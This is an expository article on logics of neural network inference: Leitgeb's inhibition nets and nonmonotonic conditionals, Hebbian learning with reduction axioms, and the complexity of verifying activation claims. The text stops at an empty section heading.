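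The conditional φ ⇒ ψ is true in a net if, whenever φ is all that the net believes at the input, it believes ψ once it settles. Only one state is identical to ⟦φ⟧, so this is the condition Prop(⟦φ⟧) ⊇ ⟦ψ⟧. The word "all" makes the conditional defeasible. When the input is bird ∧ penguin, the net still believes bird, but bird is no longer all it believes, so bird ⇒ flies does not apply. The truth of a conditional depends on the wiring of the whole net, and no pattern of activity corresponds to the conditional itself. Leitgeb notes that it will generally be impossible to assign a meaning to a single connection.

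### Leitgeb's bird–penguin net

Leitgeb's version of the bird example has four nodes besides the bias node, which plays no part here. Node n₁ excites n₂ and n₃, and n₄ blocks the connection from n₁ to n₂. The patterns, without the bias node, are

- ⟦bird⟧ = {n₁}
- ⟦flies⟧ = {n₁, n₂}
- ⟦wings⟧ = {n₁, n₃}
- ⟦penguin⟧ = {n₁, n₄}.

Everything that flies is a bird in this net, just as every penguin is, because both patterns include n₁. A negation gets all the nodes outside the original pattern, so ⟦¬flies⟧ = {n₃, n₄}. We can now check Leitgeb's examples:

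| Conditional | Input | Net settles in | Nodes needed | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird ⇒ flies ∧ wings | n₁ | n₁, n₂, n₃ | n₁, n₂, n₃ | yes |
| bird ⇒ ¬penguin | n₁ | n₁, n₂, n₃ | n₂, n₃ | yes |
| bird ∧ penguin ⇒ ¬flies ∧ wings | n₁, n₄ | n₁, n₃, n₄ | n₁, n₃, n₄ | yes |
| bird ∧ penguin ⇒ flies | n₁, n₄ | n₁, n₃, n₄ | n₁, n₂ | no |
| flies ⇒ penguin | n₁, n₂ | n₁, n₂, n₃ | n₁, n₄ | no |
| ⊤ ⇒ bird | none | none | n₁ | no |

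Unlike the four-neuron bird network used so far, this network can represent that an animal does not fly. But its negations are hard to interpret as detected features. "Not a bird" has the pattern {n₂, n₃, n₄}, the same nodes that distinguish flying things, winged things and penguins from birds in general.

### Which rules go with which nets

Each of Leitgeb's five representation theorems concerns one of the systems that Kraus and colleagues studied. A theory is a set of conditionals that contains every conditional that can be derived from it using the system's rules. It is consistent if it does not contain ⊤ ⇒ ⊥. Each theorem states that a set of conditionals is a consistent theory of the system exactly when some net in the matching class makes those conditionals and no others true.

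| System | Rules added to C | Matching class of nets |
|---|---|---|
| C | none | finite nets, with or without cycles, in which Prop(⟦φ⟧) exists for every formula φ |
| CL | Loop | nets without cycles |
| P | Loop and Or | nets without cycles, whose formulas use only an antitone set of nodes |
| CM | Monotonicity | the nets for C that have no inhibitory connections |
| M | Contraposition | the nets for P that have no inhibitory connections |

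Leitgeb gives an interpretation with two letters, p and q, under which the net that can oscillate belongs to the class for C. No formula has the pattern {n₁} under this interpretation, so the problematic input never occurs as the premise of a conditional.

The system P includes the rule Or, which infers α ∨ β ⇒ γ from α ⇒ γ and β ⇒ γ. This rule fails in the bird network. For P, Leitgeb assigns meaning to only some of the nodes and uses the rest as auxiliary nodes. Within the meaningful set, the pattern for a disjunction is the intersection of its disjuncts' patterns, and the pattern for a negation is the complement of the negated formula's pattern. The set is antitone if switching on more of its nodes from outside can turn its other nodes off but never on.

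Or then holds because α ∨ β leads to every node n in ⟦γ⟧ that ⟦α⟧ and ⟦β⟧ both lead to. If n is in both inputs, it is in their intersection, which is the input for α ∨ β. If n is missing from one of them, say ⟦β⟧, then ⟦β⟧ turns it on indirectly. The intersection is a smaller input than ⟦β⟧, and shrinking the input cannot turn n off, so the intersection also leads to n.

This restriction is severe, because no meaningful node in an antitone set can activate another. Leitgeb remarks that the bird–penguin net satisfies the conditions for P when all its nodes carry meaning, but it does not, because n₁ activates n₂. The rule Or also fails in that net. Both bird and ¬bird lead to bird → flies, whose pattern is {n₂}, but their disjunction is ⊤, which corresponds to the empty input and so activates nothing. Leitgeb concedes that antitonicity and the clauses for disjunction and negation are less well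 motivated than the rest and serve mainly to obtain the theorem.

Leitgeb also gives a condition that one can check on the wiring diagram. A set of nodes is "odd" if every path from one of its members (other than the bias node) to another passes through an odd number of inhibitory connections. Two inhibitions in a row can act like an excitation. Every odd set is antitone, so the rules of P are sound for nets of this kind, but the rules are not complete for these nets. Some antitone sets are not odd.

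System M is classical logic. Without inhibitory connections, adding input can never turn a node off, and in an antitone set it can never turn another node on either. The meaningful nodes therefore do not affect one another, and the final state contains only the input and a fixed set B of nodes that the bias node activates. So φ ⇒ ψ is true exactly when ⟦ψ⟧ ⊆ ⟦φ⟧ ∪ B, or equivalently when the ordinary formula φ → ψ is true in every settled state.

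### From a list of conditionals to a network

The construction starts from the models of Kraus and colleagues, whose states we can think of as possible situations, some more normal than others. A conditional's truth depends only on the most preferred, or most normal, states where its premise holds. Kraus and colleagues proved that every consistent theory of P, C or CL has a finite model of this kind, which Leitgeb turns into a net.

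As an example, suppose we want a net that reasons only about birds and obeys two conditionals: ⊤ ⇒ flies (birds normally fly) and penguin ⇒ ¬flies. To keep it small, assume that all birds other than penguins fly. Three situations remain, from most to least normal:

- s₁: a bird that flies and is not a penguin
- s₂: a penguin that does not fly
- s₃: a penguin that flies

The net has a bias node and one node for each situation. The bias node excites every situation's node except the most normal one's. An inhibitory connection blocks the excitation of a node when the nodes of all more normal situations are active. For example, s₁ blocks the connection from the bias node to s₂, and s₁ and s₂ together block the connection to s₃. Joint blocking requires a few auxiliary nodes. The pattern of a formula consists of the situations in which it is false.

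When the pattern for penguin, {s₁}, is switched on, s₂ stays off because s₁ blocks its excitation, and s₃ comes on because s₂ is off. The only inactive node is s₂, the most normal situation involving a penguin. The pattern for ¬flies is {s₁, s₃}, and both nodes are active, so penguin ⇒ ¬flies is true. If the input is empty instead, s₁ stays off and s₂ and s₃ come on. The pattern for flies is {s₂}, so ⊤ ⇒ flies is true.

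In general, the nodes that remain inactive represent exactly the most normal situations in which the premise holds. The final state includes the conclusion's pattern if and only if the conclusion is true in all of these situations. An active node therefore represents an excluded situation, which reverses the usual reading of neurons as detectors.

The constructions for C and CL follow the same plan but connect the neurons slightly differently. In a model for C, the preference between situations can contain a cycle, in which case the net does too. Models for CL use a strict partial order, so their nets have no cycles.

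The result carries over to threshold networks because threshold networks and inhibition nets can simulate each other. A threshold network can simulate an excitatory connection from m to n with an auxiliary neuron that has threshold 1. This neuron receives a weight of 1 from m and −1 from each node that can block the connection, so it is active exactly when m is active and nothing blocks the connection. Its own connection to n has a weight of 1, so if n also has threshold 1, n is active whenever at least one of these auxiliary neurons is. Conversely, Leitgeb shows that an inhibition net without cycles can compute any function from on/off inputs to an on/off output. A threshold neuron computes such a function of its predecessors, so a small inhibition net can replace it.

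Schultz Kisby and colleagues import the theorem for CL in this way. They require the network to be fully connected, so they also add the missing connections with weight 0. This does not change Prop but can enlarge Reach.

Other methods build networks from rules more directly by giving each proposition its own neuron. They use logic programs, which are lists of rules such as "flies if bird and not penguin". d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe two early systems of this type. KBANN (Knowledge-based Neural Networks) translates rules without negation or circular dependencies into feed-forward networks, and CILP (Connectionist Inductive Logic Programming) uses recurrent networks. *Neural logic programs and neural nets* (2024) shows that networks of threshold neurons, including those with negative weights, are equivalent to a form of logic program, and matches the networks' stable states to the program's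 solutions.

Inhibition nets can be translated into logic programs in a similar way. An excitatory connection from m to n that k can block becomes the rule "n if m and not k", and input nodes become facts. For nets without cycles, the program's solution is the state the net settles into. For Leitgeb, the main difference is that individual symbols and rules carry meaning in a logic program, whereas patterns of nodes carry it in an interpreted inhibition net. Leitgeb thinks using patterns makes the completeness theorems possible, because patterns can represent formulas of any complexity.

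### What completeness guarantees

Suppose a network must make one list of conditionals true and every conditional on a second list false. A feed-forward on/off network can do this exactly when the rules of CL derive neither ⊤ ⇒ ⊥ nor any conditional on the second list from the first list. If the rules derive a forbidden conditional, then by soundness, it is true in every network that makes the first list true. If they derive neither ⊤ ⇒ ⊥ nor a forbidden conditional, Leitgeb's construction gives a network that makes true only what the first list implies, so all the forbidden conditionals are false in it.

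Kisby, Blanco and Moss's *Reduction Axioms for Iterated Hebbian Learning* gives an example with three constraints: penguins are birds, birds normally fly, and it is not the case that penguins normally fly. A network can satisfy all three. But no feed-forward on/off network can make bird ⇒ wings and bird ⇒ flies true while making bird ∧ wings ⇒ flies false, because this would violate cautious monotonicity. A set of rules that violates only Loop requires a network with cycles.

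Consistency is a weak condition here, since it only requires that ⊤ ⇒ ⊥ does not follow from the rules. A consistent list may therefore contain both penguin ⇒ flies and penguin ⇒ ¬flies. Given penguin, the constructed network then activates every node that carries meaning, which satisfies both conditionals but is useless. Someone designing a network would also have to check that none of the intended inputs leads to ⊥.

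The constructed net also makes true only the conditionals that its list implies. The conditional bird ⇒ flies does not imply bird ∧ red ⇒ flies, because red birds might be an exception, like penguins. The net will therefore not infer that a red bird flies. We can add conditionals for red birds, small birds and noisy birds, but the theorem gives no way to decide which features are irrelevant. People usually train networks because they want them to generalize to such cases without an explicit rule.

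Size is another obstacle, because the construction for P needs at least one node for every combination of truth values that the list does not rule out. Thirty independent propositions have more than a billion combinations. Much smaller networks may obey the same list, but the theorem does not provide them. Günther (2014), in *Logical Symbolicism vs. Dynamicist Connectionism*, points out that adding one conditional to a list of rules is easy, but the corresponding network may need rewiring throughout. In Leitgeb's construction, a new conditional can change which situations are more normal than others, and so change the connections to many nodes.

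The builder must also be free to choose the patterns. Suppose someone has already assigned bird and penguin to two neurons in the lowest layer, as in the four-neuron bird network. Then no choice of weights can make penguin ⇒ bird true, because neurons in that layer respond only to the input.

### Describing a network that already exists

Günther concludes from the theorems that Leitgeb has refuted a view held by some cognitive scientists, that neural networks can represent or compute things symbolic systems cannot and that no exact description in terms of concepts could capture what they do. Günther's reason is that every network of the relevant kind has a set of conditionals that describes its inferences. *Interpreted dynamical systems and qualitative laws* (Leitgeb, 2005) extended the results for C and CL to a broader class of systems that includes artificial neural networks.

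The argument is sound for a network that comes with an interpretation, but the theorems do not provide one for a trained network. Günther acknowledges that it is an open question whether the states of actual networks have the ordering that Leitgeb's interpretation requires. For on/off networks this ordering is set inclusion, so the question is whether the patterns that stand for concepts grow as the concepts become more specific. Even with a suitable interpretation, the rules of CL describe only what all feed-forward on/off networks have in common. Because the rules are complete, anything that does not follow from them is false in some such network, so we can only establish it for a particular network by examining that network.

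For one type of recurrent network, it is possible to read a list of rules directly off the weights. Blutner, in *Nonmonotonic Inferences and Neural Networks*, studies Hopfield networks, in which every connection works equally in both directions. Activity ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that nothing is known about a feature. Each state s has an energy,

E(s) = −Σᵢ₍ᵢ₎₍ⱼ₎ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, with the sum taken once over each pair of neurons i and j,

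and the network tends to settle in states of low energy. Blutner counts t as a conclusion from s if every lowest-energy state that contains the information in s also contains t. This relation obeys cut and cautious monotonicity, like Prop.

Each weight then becomes a default rule with a strength. In Blutner's three-neuron example, the weights are 0.2 between neurons 1 and 2, 0.1 between 1 and 3, and −1 between 2 and 3. The corresponding defaults are

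- p₁ ↔ p₂, with strength 0.2
- p₁ ↔ p₃, with strength 0.1
- p₂ ↔ ¬p₃, with strength 1.

Given p₁, these cannot all be true. The best option is to give up the weakest, which gives p₂ and ¬p₃. The network produces the same result, because with neuron 1 held at 1, its lowest-energy state has neuron 2 at 1 and neuron 3 at −1. That state has an energy of −1.1. Subtracting the strength of the abandoned default from the total strength of the kept ones gives 0.2 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.1, the same number with the opposite sign. Blutner proves that the two methods always agree if each symbol has its own neuron and the premises and conclusions are conjunctions of symbols and negated symbols.

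Unlike the laws of CL, these defaults distinguish one network from another. But they only restate the weights, so they are no easier to survey, and a network of 1,000 neurons has up to 499,500 of them. The result also assumes that the network reaches its lowest-energy state. An ordinary Hopfield network can get stuck in a state that has lower energy than its neighbours but not the lowest overall. Blutner notes that reaching the overall minimum often takes gradually decreasing random noise, as in a Boltzmann machine.

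Leitgeb's networks have fixed wiring, and the theorems do not cover what happens if they are trained further. KBANN was partly meant to change its rules. According to *CPUNeSy* (2026), it built the rules into a network and then refined them with backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors. But training can destroy a rule that the designer wanted to keep. Kisby and colleagues illustrate this with the network that satisfies their three constraints about birds and penguins. They repeatedly show it puffins, which strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together. Puffins fly and share many features with penguins, so the network eventually classifies penguins as flying too.

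## What can be proved about a network's activations after it learns?

Schultz Kisby and colleagues proved an equation for Hebb's rule, a simple learning rule often summarized as "neurons that fire together wire together". The equation lets us calculate how a trained network will respond to any input from the network as it was before training. It holds for feed-forward networks whose neurons are either on or off and that apply the rule to an input repeatedly. It also explains how training on puffins can make a network activate "flies" for penguins.

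### Hebb's rule

*Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) traces the rule to a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed it as a principle of how nerve cells change. In its most basic form, the weight of the connection from m to n changes by

ΔW(m, n) = η xₘxₙ,

where xₘ and xₙ are the activities of the two neurons and η, the learning rate, is a positive number that sets the size of each step. With on/off neurons, a connection gains η if the neurons at both ends are active, and otherwise keeps its weight.

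To train a network on a state S, one computes Prop(S), the set of neurons that S eventually activates, and then applies the rule to every connection. Kisby and colleagues include the propagation step because without it the rule would strengthen no connections beyond the input layer. The network is given no target activations, so there is no error to correct.

Training on S never changes the network's response to S, though it can change the response to other inputs. The weights between neurons in Prop(S) stay the same or increase, so these neurons all stay on. The weights into neurons outside Prop(S) do not change, so those neurons stay off. If a network wrongly activates "flies" for penguins, showing it more penguins will not correct the error.

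### A logic for a single update

Kisby and colleagues published the first logic of this kind of learning in 2022. Its formula [φ+]ψ means that ψ holds after one Hebbian update on φ. They illustrate it with a network that has five input neurons, two hidden neurons (f and g) and an output neuron for "flies", all with threshold 1. One input neuron responds to birds and another, in effect, to black-and-white animals. The other three distinguish orcas, zebras and pandas.

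A penguin activates the bird neuron and the black-and-white neuron. The bird neuron activates f, which sends a weight of 2 to "flies", so the network wrongly classifies penguins as flying. The neuron g could prevent this, because it sends −2 to "flies", but the black-and-white neuron sends −2 to g, so g stays off.

The network next receives an orca as input. The orca neuron sends 3 to g, so g's total is 3 − 2 = 1, and g becomes active together with the black-and-white neuron. The update raises the weight between them from −2 to −1. A zebra then raises it to 0, and a panda raises it to 1. After these updates, a penguin activates g, the total at "flies" is 2 − 2 = 0, and the network no longer makes the mistake. A bird without black-and-white colouring still activates "flies". This example comes with *à la Mode*, a program that checks formulas in small hand-built networks. The program evaluates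 both conditionals before and after the three updates.

The network correctly classifies penguins as flightless, even though its training included no penguins and no information about whether orcas fly. It has learned to associate black-and-white colouring with g. A magpie would activate the same two input neurons as a penguin, so the network would now wrongly classify magpies as flightless.

Kisby and colleagues list axioms and rules for [φ+], state that all of them are sound, and leave completeness open. However, two of the axioms concern how learning affects propagation, and neither is sound. The axiom they call No Surprises amounts to the claim that an update never removes a neuron from the result of any input. But in their own example, the panda update removes "flies" from the result of the penguin input. An update can remove neurons because strengthening a connection can switch on a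 neuron that inhibits others.

The other axiom, Typicality Preservation, amounts to the claim that after an update on A, an input B activates nothing outside Prop(A) ∪ Prop(B). It fails when a neuron needs one signal from each of the two patterns. Suppose x needs input from both a and c, and y needs input from both x and b, with weights of ½ and thresholds of 1. The input {a, c} activates x but not y, and {a, b} activates neither. After one update on {a, c} with a learning rate of 1, a alone can activate x. The input {a, b} then activates x, and x and b together activate y, which neither input activated before the update.

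### Repeating the update

The 2024 paper studies what happens when the network repeats the update on the same input. The weights grow without limit, but the responses stop changing after a while. Schultz Kisby and colleagues give a number of repetitions that is always sufficient. For each neuron, add up its negative incoming weights, and let w be the lowest of these sums in the whole network. If t is the threshold and |N| the number of neurons, the number of repetitions is

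(t − |N| · w) / η, rounded up, and at least 1.

The paper's definition of a network allows η = 0, but the formula makes no sense in that case, so we have to assume that η is positive.

This many repetitions ensure that a single trained connection outweighs any inhibition. Suppose a connection runs from m to n and training activated both neurons. The negative weights into n sum to at least w, so when m is active, n's total is at least w plus the amount that training added. That total reaches t if training added at least t − w. The formula adds at least t − |N| · w, which is at least as much because w is never positive. The factor |N| is therefore harmless but unnecessary.

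### The reduction equation

Suppose a network trains on A in this way, and let Prop′ be forward propagation in the trained network. For every input B,

Prop′(B) = Prop(B ∪ (Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B)))).

Everything on the right-hand side refers to the network before training. Training does not affect Reach, because Reach does not depend on the weights and training does not add or remove connections.

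Schultz Kisby and colleagues prove the equation by induction on layers. The idea is easier to see using the lowest layer in which Prop(A) and Prop(B) share a neuron, which we can call the meeting layer. Training changed only connections between members of Prop(A). Below the meeting layer, B activates no members of Prop(A), so the changed connections from those layers carry no activity. The trained network therefore responds to B exactly as before, up to and including the meeting layer.

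Every member of Prop(A) above the meeting layer becomes active. The networks are fully connected across all layers, so a shared neuron in the meeting layer has a trained connection to each later member of Prop(A), and one trained connection is enough to activate its target. Neurons outside Prop(A) keep their old incoming weights, so they respond to the new activity as they would have in the original network.

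In other words, giving B to the trained network activates the same neurons as giving B to the original network and manually switching on every neuron in Prop(A) above the meeting layer. The expression Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B)) denotes these neurons and the shared ones in the meeting layer, which B activates anyway. The outer Prop is needed because the extra neurons can affect others, as x did with y in the counterexample above. If Prop(A) and Prop(B) have no neuron in common, then Prop′(B) = Prop(B), so training on A does not affect the response to B.

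The equation can fail if some connections are missing. For example, suppose a network has four neurons a, m, k and n, where a activates n, and m connects to k and k to n, both with weight 0. There is no direct connection from m to n. Training on {a, m} strengthens only the connection from a to n, so the input {m} still activates nothing else. But n is reachable from m, and the equation wrongly gives {m, n}. A direct connection of weight 0 from m to n would have made no difference before training, but training would have strengthened it and made the equation correct.

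### Training the bird network

In the bird network, t = 1, |N| = 4 and w = −1, so with a learning rate of 1 the formula gives (1 + 4) / 1 = 5 repetitions. Suppose we train the network on {bird}, which activates bird, wings and flies. The three connections between these neurons each gain 5:

| Connection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| bird to wings | 1 | 6 |
| bird to flies | 0 | 5 |
| wings to flies | 1 | 6 |
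| penguin to wings | 0 | 0 |
| penguin to flies | −1 | −1 |

Given {bird, penguin}, the trained network activates wings as before, but the total at flies is now 5 − 1 + 6 = 10, so it activates flies too. Training on the typical case has erased the exception for penguins. One repetition would have been enough, since it already brings the total to 1 − 1 + 2 = 2.

We can get the same result from the equation without training anything. Here A = {bird} and B = {bird, penguin}:

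- Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B) = {bird, wings}
- Reach({bird, wings}) = {bird, wings, flies}, and all three are in Prop(A)
- adding these to B gives all four neurons, so Prop′(B) contains all four.

For B = {penguin}, Prop(B) is {penguin}, which shares no neuron with Prop(A). So Prop′({penguin}) = {penguin}, which can be confirmed from the unchanged weights. Training changes the response to three of the sixteen possible inputs: {bird, penguin}, {wings, penguin} and {bird, wings, penguin}. Each now activates the flies neuron.

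The exception is lost whatever the weights are. If all thresholds are above zero and B includes A, every neuron in Prop(A) either belongs to A or has an active predecessor in Prop(A). The lowest-layer neurons of Prop(A) therefore all belong to A, and hence to B. The two patterns share these neurons, and after training B activates everything that A does. Training on φ to the fixed point therefore turns every true defeasible conditional φ ⇒ ψ into a strict one, so a network trained this way on "bird" cannot keep an exception for any kind of bird.

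The puffin example of Kisby and colleagues is similar. If puffins and penguins share even one input neuron, then after the network trains on puffins, a penguin activates every neuron in the later layers that a puffin does.

Training the bird network further on {bird, penguin} strengthens its mistaken association between penguins and flying. The input now activates all four neurons, so five repetitions raise the weight from penguin to flies from −1 to 4 and the weight from penguin to wings from 0 to 5. The penguin neuron, which used to inhibit flies, now activates it on its own. If the network had been trained on {bird, penguin} first, flies would have stayed off and the weight from penguin to flies would have remained inhibitory, at least until the network next trained on {bird}.

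### Translating learning out of a formula

Schultz Kisby and colleagues add an operator [φ] to the modal language of Prop and Reach. The formula [φ]ψ denotes what ψ denotes after the network has trained on ⟦φ⟧ to the fixed point. Reduction axioms let us rewrite any formula containing [φ] as an equivalent one without it. Most of these axioms are simple. Training does not change which neurons a basic proposition stands for, so [φ]p is equivalent to p. The operator can also move inside ¬, ∧ and K unchanged.

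The axiom for propagation comes from the equation. The formula [φ]⟨T⟩ψ denotes Prop′ applied to the set ⟦[φ]ψ⟧. If we substitute ⟦φ⟧ for A and ⟦[φ]ψ⟧ for B, and write ⟨T⟩ for Prop, ⟨K⟩ for Reach, ∨ for union and ∧ for intersection, we get

[φ]⟨T⟩ψ ↔ ⟨T⟩([φ]ψ ∨ (⟨T⟩φ ∧ ⟨K⟩(⟨T⟩φ ∧ ⟨T⟩[φ]ψ))).

As an example, take the claim that bird ∧ penguin ⇒ flies holds after training on bird. In this language, the input {bird, penguin} is the disjunction bird ∨ penguin, and the claim is [bird](flies → ⟨T⟩(bird ∨ penguin)). It translates into

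flies → ⟨T⟩(bird ∨ penguin ∨ (⟨T⟩bird ∧ ⟨K⟩(⟨T⟩bird ∧ ⟨T⟩(bird ∨ penguin)))).

The same calculation as before shows that this formula is true in the untrained bird network. Translations can become long because [φ]ψ occurs twice on the right-hand side of the axiom, so each additional ⟨T⟩ can double the length.

The paper prints the axiom for T instead of ⟨T⟩:

[φ]Tψ ↔ T([φ]ψ ∧ (Tφ ∨ K(Tφ ∨ T[φ]ψ))).

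We can derive the T form by replacing ψ with ¬ψ in the ⟨T⟩ form and negating both sides. The result has T¬φ in both places where the printed axiom has Tφ. To see the difference in the bird network, let φ be bird and ψ be ¬penguin. The left-hand side denotes the neurons that {penguin} does not activate after training, which are bird, wings and flies. The right-hand side of the printed axiom denotes only {bird}. With T¬φ, the two sides are equal.

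The printed version and the printed formula for φ ⇒ ψ are both correct under the reversed reading from 2022, so the mistake probably comes from mixing the two conventions. It does not affect the equation.

Schultz Kisby and colleagues interpret the axiom as a "plausibility upgrade", a term from logics of belief for a change in what an agent considers most plausible. They leave open how their operator relates to the upgrades that logicians have studied. *Iterated Belief Change as Learning* points out that belief revision traditionally requires an agent to adopt each new piece of information in full, so it is not well suited to modelling learning from noisy data. Repeating Hebb's rule to the fixed point has the same drawback, because the network strengthens the connections for each training input until they outweigh everything else, even if that input is unrepresentative.

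### How much of this is proved?

Schultz Kisby and colleagues state that they verified the main theorem and the major supporting lemmas in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by computer. According to the instructions submitted with their code, this work was still under way at the time of submission. Lean marks unproved goals with the word "sorry", and they planned to replace every "sorry" with a proof by the time they could respond to reviewers. The printed axiom for T cannot be among the verified results if Lean used the paper's definitions, since the bird network is a counterexample.

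The paper describes its completeness result as the first for any learning policy on neural networks. The result depends on having a complete list of axioms for K and T. Adding the reduction axioms to such a list makes it complete for the language with [φ]. The proof translates every formula into one without [φ], then applies the completeness of the smaller language. But the paper's own axioms for K and T are not complete, since they lack the law that rules out cycles. The reduction axioms would not need to change if a complete list were found, because they work with any such list.

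The same holds for building networks. If every consistent set of formulas without [φ] has a network that satisfies it, then so does every consistent set with [φ]. One could then ask for a network that classifies ψ as ρ and still does so after training on φ.

### Single steps

Designers usually want guarantees that hold after each update during training, not only at a fixed point. In a 2024 talk, Schultz Kisby and colleagues called this the heart of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In their paper, they call a complete logic for single updates "non-trivial", and in 2022 they did not know whether formulas about a single update could be reduced to formulas that don't involve learning.

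Formulas about the untrained network's Prop and Reach cannot predict the effect of a single update. For example, suppose a copy of the bird network has a weight of −10 instead of −1 from penguin to flies. In both networks, penguin keeps flies off whenever flies is not part of the input, so Prop and Reach are the same for all sixteen states, and every formula without learning denotes the same set in both. After one update on {bird} with a learning rate of 1, the total at flies given {bird, penguin} is 1 − 1 + 2 = 2 in the original network and 1 − 10 + 2 = −7 in the copy, so the two networks now respond differently. This difference disappears at the fixed point, which the copy needs more repetitions to reach. A logic of single updates would have to express something about the size of the weights.

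### Other learning rules

Practical versions of Hebb's rule do not let weights grow forever. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) describes a standard alternative, Oja's rule, which changes each incoming weight wᵢ of a neuron by

Δwᵢ = ηV(Eᵢ − Vwᵢ),

where Eᵢ is the activity arriving on that connection and V is the activity of the receiving neuron. If both are 1, the weight moves towards 1 and stops there, so a trained connection need not outweigh strong inhibition. The rule also changes weights that Hebb's rule leaves alone. During training on {bird}, flies is active and penguin is not, so the weight of −1 between them would shrink towards 0. The bird network would lose its exception again, but for a different reason, and the proof of the reduction equation would not apply. Nor does it apply to the robot controllers in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot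 Locomotion* (2026), which have graded activations and rescale the weights of each layer after every update to keep them from growing without bound.

For recurrent networks, *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) shows that Hebbian learning lowers the energy of the states a network is trained on. It also gives a theorem on choosing a Hopfield network's weights so that particular patterns become attractors, the states in which the network tends to settle. These guarantees concern the patterns someone wants to store, while the reduction equation covers the response to every input.

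Developers train most large networks with backpropagation. Schultz Kisby and colleagues prove nothing about it, but they call covering it a major long-term goal. Their proof relies on Hebb's rule never lowering a weight and never changing a connection outside Prop(A). Backpropagation guarantees neither, since it adjusts weights in whichever direction reduces the error. Some recent work brings Hebbian learning closer to backpropagation. The networks in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) learn by a local Hebbian rule with two feedback signals, one that strengthens a connection and one that weakens it, and the paper analyses when the combined changes follow the gradient of the error, as backpropagation does. The 2024 theorem doesn't cover this rule either, because the rule can weaken connections.

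### Could such results help with alignment?

Schultz Kisby and colleagues write that alignment "is largely a matter of building neural networks with these kinds of guarantees", and add that the idea is at an early stage. The equation provides some guarantees for the networks it covers. If Prop(A) and Prop(B) have no neuron in common, which takes two runs of the network to check, training on A is guaranteed not to change the response to B. A designer can also learn before training that a requirement cannot be met. For example, no network in this class with positive thresholds can satisfy bird ⇒ flies, train on bird to the fixed point, and still keep flies inactive for penguins.

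Extending this to systems in use would require both a theorem about backpropagation and a way to handle changes in what neurons represent. The axiom that [φ]p is equivalent to p assumes that each proposition stands for the same neurons before and after training. That is reasonable for input neurons, whose meaning comes from outside the network, but training can change what a hidden neuron responds to. Kisby and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the interpretation of neurons gets lost once a network updates, and hoped that a complete logic would let them track it. The 2024 logic keeps the interpretation fixed by definition.

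There is little sign so far of a follow-up to the 2024 paper. Schultz Kisby's CV from 2024 lists no later publication, and neither does *Kisby, Caleb Schultz*, an author page in the machine-learning research index ML Anthology. The CV does name verification and alignment as long-term goals and mentions a thesis in progress on controlling networks as they learn.

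## How hard is it to check an activation claim for every input?

Checking a defeasible conditional takes a single run of the network, but no known method for checking strict conditionals is both always correct and always fast. One run of the bird network confirms bird ⇒ flies, but the strict version fails on the input {bird, penguin}. In a large network, checking a strict conditional means searching for such a counterexample or proving that none exists.

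On/off networks without negative weights are an exception. Prop is monotonic there, so one run settles both conditionals.

Safety requirements usually have to hold for every input. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, states several of them formally. Robustness requires that for every input x in a given set, and every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in total, the network assigns x and x′ to the same class. A fairness requirement for a network that decides on loans is that any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, get the same decision.

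### Output reachability

Verification researchers usually check such a claim by asking whether a counterexample exists. The standard version is the output reachability problem, which specifies a network, a list of linear inequalities on its inputs and another on its outputs. A linear inequality compares a weighted sum with a constant, as in 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 3. The task is to decide whether some input satisfies the input constraints and leads to an output that satisfies the output constraints. If the output constraints describe unwanted behaviour and no such input exists, the network is safe on all the allowed inputs. Unlike the operator Reach, this problem depends on the weights.

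Most results concern ReLU networks. As an example, take a graded version of the bird network with the same weights and no biases, in which bird and penguin have activations b and p between 0 and 1:

wings = max(0, b) and flies = max(0, wings − p).

To check whether every input with b = 1 activates flies, we look for an input with b = 1 and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 that gives flies = 0. The input with p = 1 does this, so the claim is false.

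Questions about hidden neurons have the same form. To find out whether a hidden neuron can ever be active, we delete everything after it, treat it as the network's only output and ask whether that output can be greater than 0.

### Guessing the activation pattern

A yes/no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. No NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm unless every problem in NP has one, which is written P = NP.

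For output reachability, the obvious certificate is an input, because you can run the network on it and check the constraints. Katz and colleagues used this certificate in 2017 when they stated that the problem is NP-complete. But inputs are real numbers, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the 2017 argument does not rule out that every suitable input has far too many digits to write down.

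Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern. Let z be a neuron's total input, including its bias, and y its output. The procedure is:

1. Guess for each ReLU neuron whether it is active.
2. For each neuron guessed to be active, replace the ReLU with the identity, y = z, and add the constraint z ≥ 0. For every other neuron, replace it with zero, y = 0, and add z ≤ 0.
3. Add the constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, and look for values that satisfy everything at once.

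Every constraint is now linear, so step 3 is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. In any solution, the constraints force each neuron to have the value the network would compute, so the solution contains a suitable input. Conversely, any suitable input produces some activation pattern, and the linear program for that pattern has a solution. If z is 0, both replacements give y = 0, so either guess works. To test whether an output can be greater than 0, we maximize it with the linear program.

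If we guess that wings is active and flies is inactive in the graded bird network, the constraints are b = 1, 0 ≤ p ≤ 1, wings = b and wings − p ≤ 0, and their only solution has p = 1. If we guess that wings is inactive, we need b ≤ 0, which contradicts b = 1, so we can discard both patterns with wings inactive without trying any values of p.

The proof also closes the gap in the 2017 argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of polynomial length, so there is always a suitable input short enough to serve as a certificate.

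The activation pattern is the more natural certificate because choosing it is the only hard part of the problem. Once the pattern is fixed, the network computes a linear function, and one linear program covers all the inputs that share the pattern, even if there are infinitely many. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so if n stays below a fixed bound, we can try them all in polynomial time. A network with only identity activations needs one linear program.

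### Encoding a formula in a network

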